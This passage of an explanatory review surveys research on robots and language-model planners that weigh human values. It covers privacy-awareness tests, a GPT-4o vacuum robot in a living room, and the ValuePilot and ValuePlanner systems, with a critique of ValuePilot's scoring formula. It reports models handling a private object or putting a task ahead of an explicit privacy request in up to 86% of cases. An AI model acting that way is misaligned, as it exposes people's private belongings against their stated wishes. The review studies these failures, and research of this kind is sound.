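Most of the ten models have between 2 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers chose models used in robotics and left out general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT. They also considered Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, but its cost and usage limits made it impractical to run on more than 8,000 images.

The closest results for larger models concern privacy. In *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed models a simulated scene in which someone hides an object and says it should stay private. Another person, who doesn't know this, then asks the robot to bring everything on the desk to a public filing cabinet. The model must select every appropriate action from a list of three, one of which involves handling the private object.

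Gemini 3.1 Pro selected exactly the two harmless actions in 51% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 15%, about the same as random choice (14%), and selected all three actions more than half the time. Reasoning before answering raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 46% to 51% but lowered Qwen3.5's from 30% to 18%. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning can draw attention to the explicit command and away from the unstated wish.

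No model did best at everything. In another part of the study, models had to pick the action that people had rated most appropriate for a situation, for example when deciding whether to speak to a resident who is on the phone. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked that action 45% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for Qwen3.5.

Stating the wish openly may not solve the problem. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier text-only test in which some tasks came with a privacy request. Models put the task ahead of the request in up to 86% of cases. A robot told to put privacy first can also fail because it doesn't notice a sensitive item, such as a letter. In heavily cluttered rooms, most of the models that Wang and colleagues tested missed the sensitive item more than 40% of the time, though closer views helped a great deal.

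In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning*, Abbo, Lenaerts and Belpaeme (2026) connected GPT-4o to a small robot that imitated a vacuum cleaner and tested it in a real living room. They told it to keep the home clean while respecting the owner's values. The robot put off cleaning when someone was watching television, because of the noise, but decided to clean when the person was looking at a phone. It also held back near a lively dog, which it might have hurt or frightened.

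Abbo and colleagues observed these decisions but did not measure their accuracy. Being considerate by default was enough for the robot in every case, and nobody told it that its owner would rather have a clean floor than watch a film in quiet. None of these three studies asked a large planner to prioritize a named value over its usual choice, so the low steering scores in *RobotValues* may not apply to the strongest current models.

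### Letting a formula make the choice

Even a planner that followed every such instruction would have only the user's top value to work from, whereas a full account of the user's priorities would include a weight for each value. "Put feelings first" doesn't specify how dangerous the wet floor must be before the robot in the hallway should leave the woman for a minute. The test counts any action that serves the named value as correct, however much harm it does in other ways, although the quality checks were meant to remove reckless actions.

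Luo, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *ValuePilot*, built a system that uses such weights and doesn't leave the final choice to a language model. A small trained network reads a description of the situation and scores each possible action from −1 to 1 on six values: curiosity, energy, safety, happiness, intimacy and fairness. It learned from household situations that GPT-4 had written and scored and that people had then reviewed. The user rates the importance of each value from 0 to 1, and a fixed procedure ranks the actions:

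1. It stretches the ratings towards the extremes, so that 0.8 becomes 0.95 and 0.2 becomes 0.05.
2. For each value, it combines the action's score (70%) with a measure of how closely the size of that score matches the stretched rating (30%).
3. It adjusts the result for how strongly the situation involves that value.
4. It compares every pair of actions on every value, multiplies each comparison by the stretched rating, and puts first the action that does best against the others.

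The second step gives odd results because it uses the size of an action's effect but not its direction. The table shows the formula's results for actions that make a home safer, leave it unchanged or make it less safe.

| Action's score for safety | Result if the user rates safety 0.8 | Result if the user rates safety 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| −0.5 | −0.19 | −0.19 |

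For the user who cares about safety, the safer action gains 0.50 over the neutral one, but a dangerous action just as far from neutral loses only 0.20. For the user who hardly cares, the loss is larger than the gain. A cautious person would presumably expect the opposite. The fourth step still gives safety far more influence over the first user's ranking than over the second's, but her robot would accept risks too readily in exchange for other benefits. Matching the size of the effect made the system's rankings more like people's overall, so a designer might keep the idea and correct how it treats harm.

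### How well the formula matched people

Luo and colleagues asked people to rate the six values and then rank the actions they would take in 11 everyday situations. In one, a student has just poured the last of the orange juice on a hot day when he notices the student he lives with looking at him. The researchers gave each person's ratings to ValuePilot and to several language models, and compared the resulting rankings with the person's own.

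| Method | Similarity of rankings | Same first choice |
|---|---|---|
| ValuePilot | 73% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini, the best language model | 67% | 35% |
| ValuePilot without the user's ratings | 61% | 32% |
| Random ranking | About 60% | About 21% |

The last row, for random rankings, follows from the similarity measure and the number of actions in each question (four to six). Even a random ranking overlaps a good deal with a person's, so the 73% is less impressive than it may seem. Without the user's ratings, the system's full ranking was hardly better than chance.

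The researchers surveyed 40 people but kept data from only 10 after screening the answers for "rationality", based partly on which values people thought each action involved. This may have removed people whose choices didn't fit their stated values, who are the hardest for any such system to help.

ValuePilot uses the user's own values, but people answered questions about what they would do themselves, which may differ from what they would want a robot to do for them. The student with the juice might drink it all and apologise later, yet be embarrassed if a robot took the last carton from his housemate on his behalf.

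### An agent with its own priorities

In *Bridging Values and Behavior*, Zhang and colleagues also put a layer for values above the one that plans actions, but the values are the agent's own. Their system, ValuePlanner, controls a simulated character who lives alone, gets hungry and tired, and has no instructions to follow. The character's personality is a list of weights for seven values, so one character might care most about pleasure and another about looking after the home.

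A language model proposes a list of goals, such as a tidy table or a full cup, and then, given a second prompt, criticises the list in up to four rounds. Conventional planning software works out the steps for each goal. If the software can't find a way to reach a goal, the language model revises the list. The model also reviews the remaining goals after each success, so that the character can, for example, carry two things at once.

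To score a day's activity, another language model rates how much each step helped or harmed each value, from −10 to 10, without regard to the character's priorities. A program then computes a weighted sum of these ratings, using the character's weights.

This sum resembles ValuePilot's, but it is used to score the result rather than to choose the action. The language model is given the weights and tries to maximise the total by reasoning in words, so it could still neglect a value, as the planners in *RobotValues* did. The 2017 care agent and ValuePilot avoid that failure because changing a weight always changes the calculation that selects the action.

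ValuePlanner's average total was 17.1, compared with 11.9 for the best of four alternatives. It also performed more kinds of action, averaging 16 compared with fewer than 11. But it did not follow its assigned priorities more closely. When a language model inferred the order of the character's values from its actions, agreement with the assigned order was 0.80, compared with 0.81 for the simplest alternative, which chose one goal at a time. The higher total may come largely from doing more rather than weighing values better.

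The researchers also ran two small studies with people. In the first, 13 participants judged which of two activity records better served each value, and their answers broadly agreed with the language model's scores. In the second, people read 16 records and tried to work out the character's priorities, and they did clearly better than chance. People can therefore partly infer the weights from the behaviour, which would help a user notice that a robot had the wrong ones. Neither study tested whether people would want to live with such a robot.

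Giving ValuePlanner Vera's weights would not be enough to make it an assistant. If she valued pleasure highly, the robot would spend the evening playing games instead of making her dinner. The scores would have to measure what each action does for her. The list of values would also need to change. Zhang and colleagues merged benevolence and conformity into care for the home, reasoning that their character has nobody else to consider, so the robot in the hallway would have a reason to mop the floor but no reason to comfort the woman.
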